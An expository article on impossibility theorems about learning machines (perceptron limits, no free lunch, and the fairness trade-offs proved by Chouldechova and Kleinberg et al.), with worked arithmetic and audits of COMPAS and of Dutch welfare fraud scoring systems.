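# Impossibility theorems about learning machines that held up in practice

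## What a limitative theorem is, and when one binds a real system

In machine learning, a limitative theorem is a proof that no system of a stated kind can meet a stated requirement under stated assumptions. Researchers have proved such theorems about learning machines since the 1960s. Engineers got past some of the supposed limits within a generation, because people had concluded more from the proofs than was actually proved. Other theorems describe problems that the builders of real systems did run into. For example, in the dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, the two sides relied on fairness tests that conflict with each other.

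### Classifiers, data and guarantees

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might label a photograph of a mole "harmless" or "suspicious". A learning algorithm, or learner, derives the sorting rule from a training set. This is a collection of examples with the right answers attached, such as several thousand photographs, each with a pathologist's finding. The goal is for the classifier to do well on photographs outside that collection.

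To prove anything about unseen cases, theorists need some account of where cases come from. They suppose a data distribution, which gives each possible pair of input and correct answer its probability of turning up. A supervised learning problem, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets it out, begins with such a distribution, a loss function (a rule that puts a number on each mistake) and a hypothesis class (the set of rules from which the learner may choose). If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the expected loss of a classifier h is simply its error rate:

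error(h) = probability that h(x) ≠ y, for a pair (x, y) drawn at random from the distribution.

An error rate is an average, but a clinic might want a worst-case guarantee, a stronger statement that holds for every case in some range. The range may consist of inputs (every photograph that differs slightly from one the classifier gets right) or of whole distributions (every hospital, every camera). Such guarantees matter most when somebody is trying to make the system fail. They are also easy to refute, since one bad case is enough. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, cite a textbook theorem of this form: for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do poorly, while another learner does perfectly. The theorem doesn't establish how often such tasks occur in practice.

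### How a limitative theorem is built

A limitative theorem has assumptions about the system and its data, a requirement, and an argument that the two together lead to a contradiction. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, gave a proof short enough to follow from end to end. Its subject is the perceptron, an early kind of neural network that grew out of the work of the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. A perceptron judges a black-and-white figure X by adding up evidence from many small detectors. Each detector φ gives a 1 or a 0, each has a weight α, and the perceptron answers yes when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold θ:

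yes exactly when Σ α·φ(X) > θ.

Training adjusts the weights and the threshold. The detectors stay as they are.

The assumption is that each of the perceptron's detectors depends only on points within a region of some fixed diameter. The requirement is that the perceptron answer yes to every connected figure and no to every disconnected one. Four figures can be drawn that are each many diameters long and differ only at their two ends. The first is disconnected. A certain change at either end connects it, but making both changes leaves it disconnected.

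Let s be the plain figure's weighted sum minus the threshold. The right answer is no, so s must be zero or less. The change on the left adds a, and s + a must be above zero. The change on the right adds b, and s + b must also be above zero, so b is positive. No detector is wide enough to cover both ends, so the figure with both changes scores s + a + b. That is larger than s + a and therefore above zero, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes to a figure in pieces, and no choice of weights gets all four figures right. For instance, if s = −1 and a = b = 2, the figure with both changes scores 3.

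Nobody disputes the proof, which covers exactly the machines that satisfy its assumptions. A theorem *binds* a real system when the system meets those assumptions, exactly or nearly, and someone had to give something up as a result. People read a theorem *too broadly* when they conclude more about real systems than its assumptions justify.

### Perceptrons and the death of neural networks

The result on connected figures was part of a larger theory. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, had classified tasks by their order, the smallest number k for which a perceptron can perform the task with detectors that each depend on at most k points. Exclusive-or (XOR), whether two on-off inputs differ, has order 2, so a perceptron whose detectors each depend on one input cannot compute it. Parity, whether the number of black points is odd, requires a detector that depends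 on every point in the picture. Connectedness has no finite order.

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, recalled that many readers took the book as proof that the whole neural-network approach to modelling the mind was dead, when it had shown serious limits of one-layer networks. Papert also conceded that the book misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were the heart of the field. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, in a study of the controversy, attributes the official verdict against neural networks to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach based on explicit rules, and to its hold on funding and authority.

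Later networks broke the assumption that the detectors are fixed. In *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained networks with intermediate layers by working backwards from each error to the weights that contributed to it. They wrote that the ability to create useful new features distinguished their method from the older perceptron procedure. A small network of this kind learned XOR in 2,232 rounds of training, a pace that Papert mildly criticizes in his account of the experiment.

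### No free lunch

David Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) established the no-free-lunch theorem. For any two learners, there are, loosely speaking, as many target rules for which the first predicts unseen examples better as there are for which the second does. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no tasks, every learner gets 50 percent of unseen examples right.

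The proof can consist of counting. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which an unknown rule maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range. The training set shows that the rule maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. About 288 quintillion rules (19^16) fit this data, and exactly one nineteenth of them lead to each possible answer for 0. Guessing that 0 also maps to itself feels natural only to someone who already prefers simple rules.

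Some writers concluded from this that every problem needs its own specially designed learner; Goldblum and colleagues list examples from 1999 to 2013. More recently, writers have applied the theorem to artificial general intelligence. *The Relativity of AGI (2026)* uses it to argue that "general learning" has no meaning until someone specifies a range of tasks. This argument works against a machine meant to learn every conceivable task, but not against one that learns the tasks people actually have. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made much the same distinction, between general and universal intelligence, in an exchange covered in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*.

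The no-free-lunch theorem's assumption that fails is its uniform average, which counts every possible assignment of labels equally even though nearly all of them are noise. No program could describe random labels in much less space than it takes to list them, but Goldblum and colleagues, using trained networks as compressors, described the labels of most of their tabular datasets and of two standard image collections in far less. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calls the uniform average a tool for proving other things and had never recommended it as a description of the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, instead attribute the mismatch to the theorem's assumption that a learner works from data alone, since many standard algorithms also take in a model that somebody chooses for each application.

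On a narrower reading, the theorem still shows that a learner has to start with some bias, a preference among rules that its data did not supply. Wolpert points out that showing the world to be non-uniform does not, by itself, favour any particular algorithm. Ebtekar and colleagues add that the bias cannot ultimately come from past problems, because learning a bias from them is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies to it. *The Illusion of Replacement (2026)*, a review of specialized models, uses this narrower reading to ask whether a general-purpose model's bias suits a given task.

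### Why other theorems might have fared better

These theorems may have held up because their assumptions can be checked and real systems meet them. Being checkable is clearly not enough. Anyone could check whether a network trained its detectors, and the labels of real datasets could have been compressed long before Goldblum and colleagues did it, but in both cases the theorem's assumption turned out to be false. Real systems might meet the assumption of a theorem that requires only that some outcome be more common in one group of people than in another, which can be checked from records. Intermediate cases are harder. A proof may assume that data follow a bell-shaped distribution, which photographs do not, and the proof often gives no way to decide whether they are close enough.

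Another candidate is whether a limit still holds when a system has to meet the requirement only approximately. Many theorems rule out perfection, which engineers seldom need. A perceptron with narrow detectors must get at least one of the four figures above wrong, so if they turn up equally often and nothing else does, its error rate is at least 25 percent, however it is tuned. But if such figures make up only one picture in ten thousand, the same proof forces an error rate of just one in forty thousand, which few users would notice. So it helps to know how large a loss a theorem forces, and on what data.

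Perhaps the theorems that lasted are also those whose limits can't be overcome by adding a resource the proof left out, such as more layers, data, computing power or information. The perceptron results did badly by this standard, and Minsky and Papert had seen part of the reason by 1967. They noted that a two-layer machine handles parity neatly, though it would still need an exponential number of units for connectedness. They also proved that a machine working one step at a time can determine connectedness with very little memory. For a grid of a million squares, their bound is roughly 40 squares of tape. The perceptron failed because it had to weigh all the evidence in a single pass.

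Theorists distinguish limits set by the available data from limits set by computing power. An information-theoretic limit holds however much computing power is available, because the data do not contain the answer. A conditional hardness result is a proof that a task is slow to compute if an unproved conjecture is true. Such a result no longer establishes a practical limit if someone refutes the conjecture or users find that their cases are not the slow ones.

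The remaining possibility is that a theorem lasts when it constrains the task, or the evidence available for it, rather than one class of machine. Designers can abandon a class of machine more easily than they can abandon the task. Papert thought the task was the real subject of *Perceptrons* all along. The book examined what networks are good for instead of whether they are good, and to the surprise of both authors it turned into a study of geometry. This overlaps with the point about resources, since a proof may leave out new kinds of machine, but the two points are distinct because a limit that applies to every machine with three training examples may vanish with three thousand.

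The no-free-lunch theorem has both of the last two candidate properties. It applies to every learner that works from data alone, not just to one class of machine, and no amount of computing power gets round it. Yet it did not stop anyone from building a learner that works on many kinds of task. So if those two properties matter, they are not enough unless the theorem's assumptions about the world are also true.

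### What would count as evidence

A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Showing that the theorem binds a real system also requires evidence that the system meets those assumptions and that somebody gave something up because of the theorem. Whether the result has been fully proved also needs checking, because writing on deep learning mixes full theorems with sketches and observed regularities. Zhao's monograph therefore labels each kind separately. An observed regularity may fail in the next network even after holding in a hundred, which cannot happen with a theorem whose hypotheses are met.

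Controlled experiments come closest to testing causes. Researchers vary one thing, hold the rest steady and measure what changes. Goldblum and colleagues, for example, took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, reshaped them into images, and fed them to networks of a type built for computer vision. The networks did better with the correct labels than with random ones, which should not have happened if each kind of problem needed its own kind of learner. However, results from small networks and convenient datasets may not carry over to a large commercial system. Failure is also weaker evidence than success, because one network that learns XOR refutes the claim that no network can, while a network that fails to learn it may only have been poorly trained.

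A benchmark is a fixed task with a common test set, on which many teams report scores over the years. The record shows what the best known methods had achieved by a given date, often after much effort by motivated researchers. A score above a supposed ceiling shows that the ceiling, or one of its assumptions, was wrong for that task. A long period without improvement is harder to interpret, because it might reflect a true limit, a shortage of ideas, or researchers moving on to other work.

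Benchmarks also rest on the assumption that methods which did well on held-out examples will do well on further ones. Wolpert imagines a scientist who always picks the method with the *worst* score on held-out data. Over all possible targets, this scientist beats a colleague who picks the method with the best score as often as the reverse. Wolpert remarks that nobody debates the assumption that justifies the colleague's choice, and that nobody has managed to write it down.

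In an audit, an outside examiner obtains the decisions of a system in use and the later outcomes, then works out who was wrongly flagged and how often. This is the most direct evidence that a limit harmed real people. It does not show that the harm was unavoidable, because a badly designed system can produce the same figures as a well-designed one constrained by a theorem. To tell these apart, the examiner has to show that no available alternative would have done better. The records are also incomplete. For example, a bank that turns down an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan.

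Extraction tests try to recover training data from the output of a model that generates text or images, usually by running many prompts and comparing the results with known documents. A long, unusual passage that comes back word for word is close to conclusive evidence that the model retained it, since the model would be very unlikely to produce it by chance. If nothing comes back, the testers have learned only that their prompts failed, and better prompts may succeed later. Recovering a passage also doesn't show that the model had to retain it to perform well, which is the stronger claim of a theorem about memorization.

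## The proof that a risk score cannot meet three fairness tests at once

Courts, banks and employers use risk scores to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, repay a loan or do well in a job. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score for reoffending, wrongly flagged Black defendants far more often than white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that an imperfect score that is equally reliable for two groups must have unequal error rates if the groups reoffend at different rates.

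### Reading the criteria off one table

All the quantities in the dispute come from a table with four boxes. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, give an invented example of 1,000 women on parole, some of whom an algorithm flags as likely to reoffend:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 300 (true positives) | 200 (false negatives) |
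| Did not reoffend | 200 (false positives) | 300 (true negatives) |

The base rate is the share of the group who reoffend, here 500 of 1,000, or 50%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the algorithm wrongly flags, here 200 of 500, or 40%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it misses, also 200 of 500, or 40%. Precision, which statisticians call positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged people who reoffend, here 300 of 500, or 60%.

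A fairness criterion requires some measure of the algorithm's results to be the same in every group. *Predictive parity* requires equal precision. *Error rate balance* requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. *Statistical parity* requires the algorithm to flag the same share of each group. This may suit hiring or university admissions, but Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.

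Calibration applies to the score itself, before anyone chooses a cutoff for flagging people. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the outcome occurs among people given that score, in every group. Of the people who score 30%, for example, about 30% should reoffend, whichever group they belong to. Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a court flags everyone who scores 60% or more, and the only such scores are 60% and 90%. If one group's flagged members are split evenly between the two scores, precision for that group is 75%. If three quarters of the other group's flagged members score 60%, precision for that group is only 67.5%, even though the score is calibrated in both groups.

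### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova connected the error rates to precision with a short equation. Take a group of N people with base rate p.

1. The number who reoffend is pN. The algorithm catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are pN(1 − FNR) true positives.
2. True positives make up a share PPV of everyone flagged. The total number flagged is therefore pN(1 − FNR)/PPV.
3. The remaining share of the flagged, 1 − PPV, are false positives. There are pN(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV of them.
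4. The false positive rate is that number divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. N cancels, which leaves:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This formula follows from counting the people in each cell of the table, and it holds whenever the algorithm correctly flags at least one reoffender and at least one person does not reoffend. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both groups. The first factor, the odds of reoffending, differs whenever the base rates differ, so the false positive rates must differ too, unless precision is perfect and both rates are zero.

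Suppose a second group of 1,000 has a base rate of 40%, and the algorithm again has a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 40%. Of the 400 people who reoffend, the algorithm correctly flags 240. Those 240 must be 60% of everyone flagged, so it flags 400 people in total, 160 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is 160 out of the 600 people who do not reoffend, or 26.7%, compared with 40% in the first group. A person who does not reoffend is therefore one and a half times as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate.

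A designer can choose which quantity to leave unequal. The table shows what happens to the second group if the first stays as it is:

| Held equal in both groups | First group (base rate 50%) | Second group (base rate 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision 60%, FNR 40% | FPR 40% | FPR 26.7% |
| Precision 60%, FPR 40% | FNR 40% | FNR 10% |
| FPR 40%, FNR 40% | Precision 60% | Precision 50% |

The middle row may be unachievable, because it requires an algorithm that misses only a tenth of the second group's reoffenders. The alternative is to make the algorithm worse for the first group, where it would have to miss 60% of reoffenders to lower the false positive rate to 26.7%. Chouldechova suggests that letting precision differ may sometimes be the best choice.

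Any two of these three quantities can be equal across groups at the same time. Defrance and De Bie (2023) checked seven common criteria, each of which equalizes one quantity from the table, and found that every pair can hold together when base rates differ. Some sets of three can too, so these criteria conflict only in certain combinations of three or more.

### The theorem for scores

Many tools produce a score instead of a plain yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that stand for probabilities and set three conditions:

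- **Calibration within groups.** In each group, the share of people with the outcome matches the score, at every score.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are the counterpart of equal error rates for scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

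The proof needs only averages. In a group with base rate p, let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. The average over the whole group is (1 − p)x + py. Calibration makes this equal to p, because among people who share a score, the scores add up to the number who have the outcome. So

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

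The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With a base rate of 50%, the equation becomes x = 1 − y. With a base rate of 40%, it becomes x = ⅔(1 − y). Both can be true only if y = 1 and x = 0. Since no score can exceed 100% or fall below zero, everyone with the outcome must have a score of 100% and everyone without it a score of zero.

The conflict appears in the two invented groups when each person's score is the reoffending rate of the flagged or unflagged people in their own group, which makes the score calibrated. Flagged people score 60% in both groups, while unflagged people score 40% in the first group and 26.7% in the second. Non-reoffenders then average 48% in the first group but 35.6% in the second, and reoffenders average 52% in the first but 46.7% in the second.

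If the base rates are equal, the two groups give the same equation and the contradiction disappears. A score that assigns everybody the base rate then meets all three conditions. That score cannot tell people apart, but more informative scores may also meet the conditions. A badly built score can still fail them, even with equal base rates. The other exception, perfect prediction, requires that people with identical records always have identical outcomes. Berk and colleagues write that neither exception is ever met in practice, apart from highly stylized examples.

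### Why judges, data and computing power make no difference

Both proofs can be applied to human judgment because neither refers to a computer. Kleinberg and colleagues define a score as any rule that assigns probabilities to people based on what is known about them, so their theorem also covers a parole board that rates prisoners by intuition. Chouldechova's identity would hold even for a judge who gives no number and only releases or detains defendants, if the later conduct of all the defendants were known, because they could then be sorted into a four-box table by decision and conduct. Raghavan (2024) concludes in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that the difficulty comes from predicting risk, whether a person or a machine does it.

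More records of the same kind don't help either. The theorem assumes that the scorer already knows the exact probability of the outcome for every combination of features, which is the most that unlimited records could reveal. Extra computing power doesn't help for the same reason. Telling the scorer each person's group doesn't help, because the proof already allows for features that reveal it. The theorem is therefore an information-theoretic limit. New kinds of information about each person could improve the predictions and so reduce the conflict, but only perfect information would remove it.

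Some designs avoid the theorem by changing what has to meet the conditions. Raghavan describes classifiers that decide some cases and pass the rest to a person. If the cases a classifier keeps happen to have equal base rates across groups, it can meet every criterion on those cases. The theorem still applies to the whole process, including the person's decisions. In a design by Reich and Vijaykumar, the score is calibrated and the yes-or-no decisions based on it have equal error rates. This works because each criterion applies at a different stage, but the decision-maker has to apply the cutoff mechanically.

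### No finite checklist certifies fairness

These results rule out particular combinations of criteria but leave open whether a better checklist could certify fairness. Specialists in educational and employment testing were already proposing rival definitions of a fair test in the 1960s and 1970s. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) argue in *The Pokémon Theorem* that the debate never ended because no finite checklist can certify fairness.

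In the theorem's basic setting, a criterion assigns a number to each person's features, such as 1 if the algorithm flags the person and 0 if it does not, and requires both groups to have the same average. The theorem assumes that the two groups' features are distributed differently. Even if the groups pass every criterion on a finite list, they fail some other criterion.

Two groups can meet every criterion on a finite list and still differ. Suppose the only criterion is that both groups have the same average score. In one group, 30% of people score 0.2, 40% score 0.5 and 30% score 0.8. In the other, the shares are 20%, 60% and 20%. Both averages are 0.5, but a cutoff of 0.7 flags 30% of the first group and 20% of the second. Adding the flagged share to the list would rule out this pair, but if features can take infinitely many values, other pairs would meet both criteria and still differ.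 For a list of m criteria, if we divide the possible features into m + 2 regions and move people between regions in one group, the share in each region is an unknown. The m criteria and the requirement that the shares add up to 100% give only m + 1 equations for m + 2 unknowns, so some rearrangement always changes the group while still meeting every criterion.

The general proof is geometric. It maps each group's distribution of features to a vector in a space that usually has infinitely many dimensions, and different distributions get different vectors. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' vectors. Each criterion is a direction v, and the groups pass it when v is perpendicular to δ, written ⟨v, δ⟩ = 0. If the distributions differ, δ is not zero, so ⟨δ, δ⟩ > 0 and the groups fail the criterion in the direction of δ, however many others they pass. The argument doesn't use base rates,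 so the result holds even when they are equal.

To recover the earlier theorem, Matsui Smola and Smola move to infinite checklists. One list requires equal error rates at every possible cutoff. A score that passes has the same distribution in both groups among people with the outcome, and likewise among people without it. Another list requires calibration at every score. If a score passes both lists and the base rates are p₁ and p₂, then averaging gives

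p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(y − x),

where x and y are the average scores defined earlier. When the base rates differ, y − x must equal 1, so the score is perfect. This is the conclusion of Kleinberg and colleagues, whose version needs only equal averages. The contradiction comes from much the same arithmetic as in 2016. The new theorem supplies a reason for wanting infinite lists in the first place.

There is also a version for finite lists of criteria. If a calibrated score passes the best m criteria for equal error rates, its average distance from the true outcome (0 or 1) is at most 1/(√(m + 1) × |p₁ − p₂|). This bound is weak because no score can be further than 1 from the outcome, and with base rates of p₁ = 50% and p₂ = 40%, the bound drops below 1 only when m reaches 100.

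The phrase "certify fairness" can also lead people to read the theorem too broadly. A finite list can't certify that two groups have identical distributions, but the groups may differ in some feature that affects no decision. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the application. They also note that finite lists are enough when there are only finitely many possible values. For a score with ten possible values, like the COMPAS score, nine comparisons would establish that two groups have the same distribution of scores. An auditor who cares about a few specific error rates can check those directly.

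### Which test is right, and how large the conflict is

None of these proofs favours one criterion over another. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The principle that like cases deserve like treatment does not settle which criterion to use either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, both sides of the COMPAS dispute can appeal to it, because people may be alike in their score or in what they later do.

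Supporters of calibration, such as the philosopher Brian Hedden, argue that a score should provide the same evidence about everyone who receives it, and they doubt that error rates measure unfair treatment. Suppose 1,000 people, each with a 90% risk of reoffending, join the first invented group and the algorithm flags them all. About 100 of them will not reoffend, so the group's false positive rate rises from 40% to 50%, although the algorithm treats everyone else as before. In defense of error rates, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that calibration concerns what to believe, while fairness concerns what to do. Chouldechova shows that if a flag brings a harsher penalty, a higher false positive rate means more punishment for people who would not have reoffended. That argument is much weaker if a high score leads to help instead of jail. Raghavan finds no consensus among scholars. Green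 and Hu, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, object to the whole framing because a conflict between statistics need not make fairness itself impossible.

The proofs also take the recorded outcome as given. Courts record arrests, and Chouldechova notes that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI figures then available. If police catch offenders in one group more often, the recorded base rates may differ even if the true rates are the same. The theorem would still apply to the records, but error rates calculated from them could mislead.

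*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives a formula for how badly a score must fail the three conditions in total. For any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, a weighted sum of its departures from the conditions equals its mean squared error times a measure of how differently the outcome is distributed between the groups. That measure is one group's share of all reoffenders minus the same group's share of all non-reoffenders. The 2016 theorem follows because the sum is zero only if the score is perfect or the base rates are equal.

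For the calibrated score in the invented example, the mean squared error is 0.227. The first group supplies 55.6% of reoffenders and 45.5% of non-reoffenders, a difference of 0.101. Multiplying the error by this difference gives a total of about 0.023. If the second group's base rate were 49% instead of 40%, with the same precision and false negative rate, the total would fall to about a tenth of that. The false positive rates would then be 40% and 38.4%. Few people would notice that gap, but the theorem would still apply.

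## Audits of risk scores in use, from COMPAS to welfare fraud detection

ProPublica's audit of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, shows how large the conflict was in one real system. Judges there use the score mainly to decide whether to release a defendant before trial.

### The figures from Broward County

Through a public records request, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who received their scores before trial. COMPAS rates people from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a person as reoffending if police made a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court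 hearing. A medium or high score counted as a flag. For the 6,150 Black and white defendants with two years of records, their tables give these results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were 1.7 times as likely as Black defendants to have received a low score.

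Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique, and the close precision figures in ProPublica's own table support the company's claim of equal reliability. ProPublica also quotes the company's dismissal of the wrong predictions as being of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". This has some logic, since a judge knows a defendant's score but not what the defendant will do. But a defendant who stays out of trouble has just as good a reason to ask how often the system flags such people by mistake.

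Two outside teams then reanalysed the data. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, applied the bias standards for educational and psychological tests, under which a given score should predict the same outcome in each group. Police rearrested 29% of low-scoring white defendants and 35% of low-scoring Black defendants. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high ones. Adding race to a model that already included the COMPAS score did not significantly improve its predictions. The team found no evidence of racial bias, although its tables show false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white ones.

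Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, also found that white and Black defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Among defendants who scored 7, for instance, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. They pointed out that this pattern makes the disparity ProPublica reported unavoidable, because the two groups' overall reoffending rates differ. All the parties used the same records and got similar numbers, and they disagreed mainly about which numbers measure fairness.

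### How much of the gap the base rates explain

The Black false positive rate was 1.91 times the white one. Putting ProPublica's counts into Chouldechova's identity splits that ratio into three factors:

1.91 = 1.63 × 0.85 × 1.38.

The first factor comes from the base rates, the second from precision, and the third from the share of reoffenders the score flagged (72% for Black and 52% for white defendants). If the second and third factors had been equal in both groups, a white false positive rate of 23.5% would correspond to a Black rate of 38.3%. By this calculation, the base rates explain about 15 of the 21 percentage points in the gap between the two rates.

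How much of the gap in false positive rates base rates explain depends on what is held equal, so the other six points aren't simply a defect of COMPAS. Corbett-Davies and colleagues considered a stricter condition than equal precision, under which unflagged people also reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Across the two groups together, 62% of flagged and 32% of unflagged defendants reoffended. If those rates had held exactly for each race, COMPAS would have had to flag 65% of Black and 25% of white defendants to match the base rates. The false positive rates would have been 51% and 16%, a wider gap than the one ProPublica reported. The real gap was narrower because COMPAS didn't fully meet the condition, mostly among people with low scores, where Black defendants reoffended more often than white ones.

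To close the gap by bringing the Black false positive rate down to 23.5%, with precision still at 63%, COMPAS would have had to miss 62% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. In a follow-up study, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated how equalizing false positive rates would affect violent crime. They built their own risk model from the Broward data, without using race, and compared rules that would each detain 30% of defendants. Under the rule that prevented the most violent crime, 32% of Black and 14% of white defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime would be detained. Equalizing those two rates would increase violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people detained would be people the first rule would release.

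The theorem applies here because the base rates differed, prediction was far from perfect, and either some defendants or the public had to be harmed. The gap is also hard to blame on a peculiarity of COMPAS, since a different model in the follow-up study produced a similar one.

But the theorem doesn't determine the size of the gap, which also depends on the cutoff. Flores and colleagues objected that ProPublica had lumped medium scores with high ones. When they counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black and 5% for white defendants. The gap halved in percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates rose from about 1.9 to 2.9. ProPublica replied that the disparity was starker at this cutoff and that, according to Northpointe's own user guide, medium scores also attract the interest of supervising agencies.

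In one of its replies, ProPublica wrongly concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In its own table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The reporters had relied on the likelihood ratio, the share of reoffenders flagged divided by the share of non-reoffenders flagged, which was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. This ratio measures how much a flag raises the odds of reoffending, but the odds before the flag were higher among Black defendants. If precision is equal and base rates differ, the likelihood ratios must differ.

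### Objections to the data

Corbett-Davies and colleagues warned in 2016 that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, or bias in the decision to arrest, could exaggerate the difference in base rates between Black and white defendants. Some of the "false positives" of both races had presumably committed crimes that police never traced to them, so the arithmetic above holds for rearrest but may be wrong for reoffending.

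Courts add another distortion because a defendant in jail has little opportunity to reoffend. If judges release Black and white defendants by different standards, the released defendants an auditor can observe are not comparable samples of the two groups. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, treat this selection problem as a basic obstacle to measuring discrimination in bail decisions and developed statistical methods to get around it.

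Flores and colleagues also objected to ProPublica's sample. They argued that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, so ProPublica was wrong to test them on defendants awaiting trial. ProPublica replied that Broward County used the score mainly for defendants awaiting trial. ProPublica has the better argument for an audit of a deployed system, because these are the people the county actually scored. The objection is stronger as a criticism of the county for using the scales on them.

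*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a data-processing mistake in the two-year samples that many later studies reused. If such a mistake leaves too many reoffenders in a sample, in the same proportion for both races and at every score, it inflates the base rates and precision but doesn't change the false positive rates or any of the three factors in the calculation above. Mismatched records are a separate problem, and ProPublica found errors in 3.75% of the 400 cases it checked at random.

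COMPAS also predicts only moderately well. Flores and colleagues found that when one person reoffended and another did not, the first had the higher score about 70% of the time. ProPublica's comparable figures were 64% for the three risk categories and 66% for the full scale, below the 70% that Northpointe describes as satisfactory. Researchers have argued over whether people would predict better. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues interpret an experiment with untrained volunteers as showing that the algorithm beat individuals and matched a group of 20.

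Weak prediction makes the fairness conflict worse, and Elzayn and Goldin's formula shows by how much. A score that gave everyone in the Broward sample the same probability would have a mean squared error of 0.249. Sorting people into flagged and unflagged groups lowers it only to 0.226. The total departure from the three fairness conditions is proportional to this error, so COMPAS in its two-category form removed only about 9% of the conflict that would exist with no individual prediction. Better information could in principle remove much more, but the model that Corbett-Davies and colleagues built from the available records ranked violent reoffenders only slightly better than COMPAS did, at 75% against 73%.

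### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A Dutch national system for detecting fraud in childcare benefits contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Rotterdam later suspended a welfare fraud model after journalists found that it was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. The journalists also learned that the city had never tested for such bias.

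Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit applicants at home, so a wrong flag could be distressing even though it did not lead to automatic rejection. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version:

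| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 60.4% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |

These figures imply base rates of about 60% for non-Dutch and 47% for Dutch applicants. That difference alone would make the non-Dutch false positive rate 1.67 times the Dutch one, close to the actual ratio of 1.70. This closely resembles Broward County, but the base rates here are even less reliable. The outcome was an official's judgment that an application deserved investigation, which the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labeled as deserving investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits.

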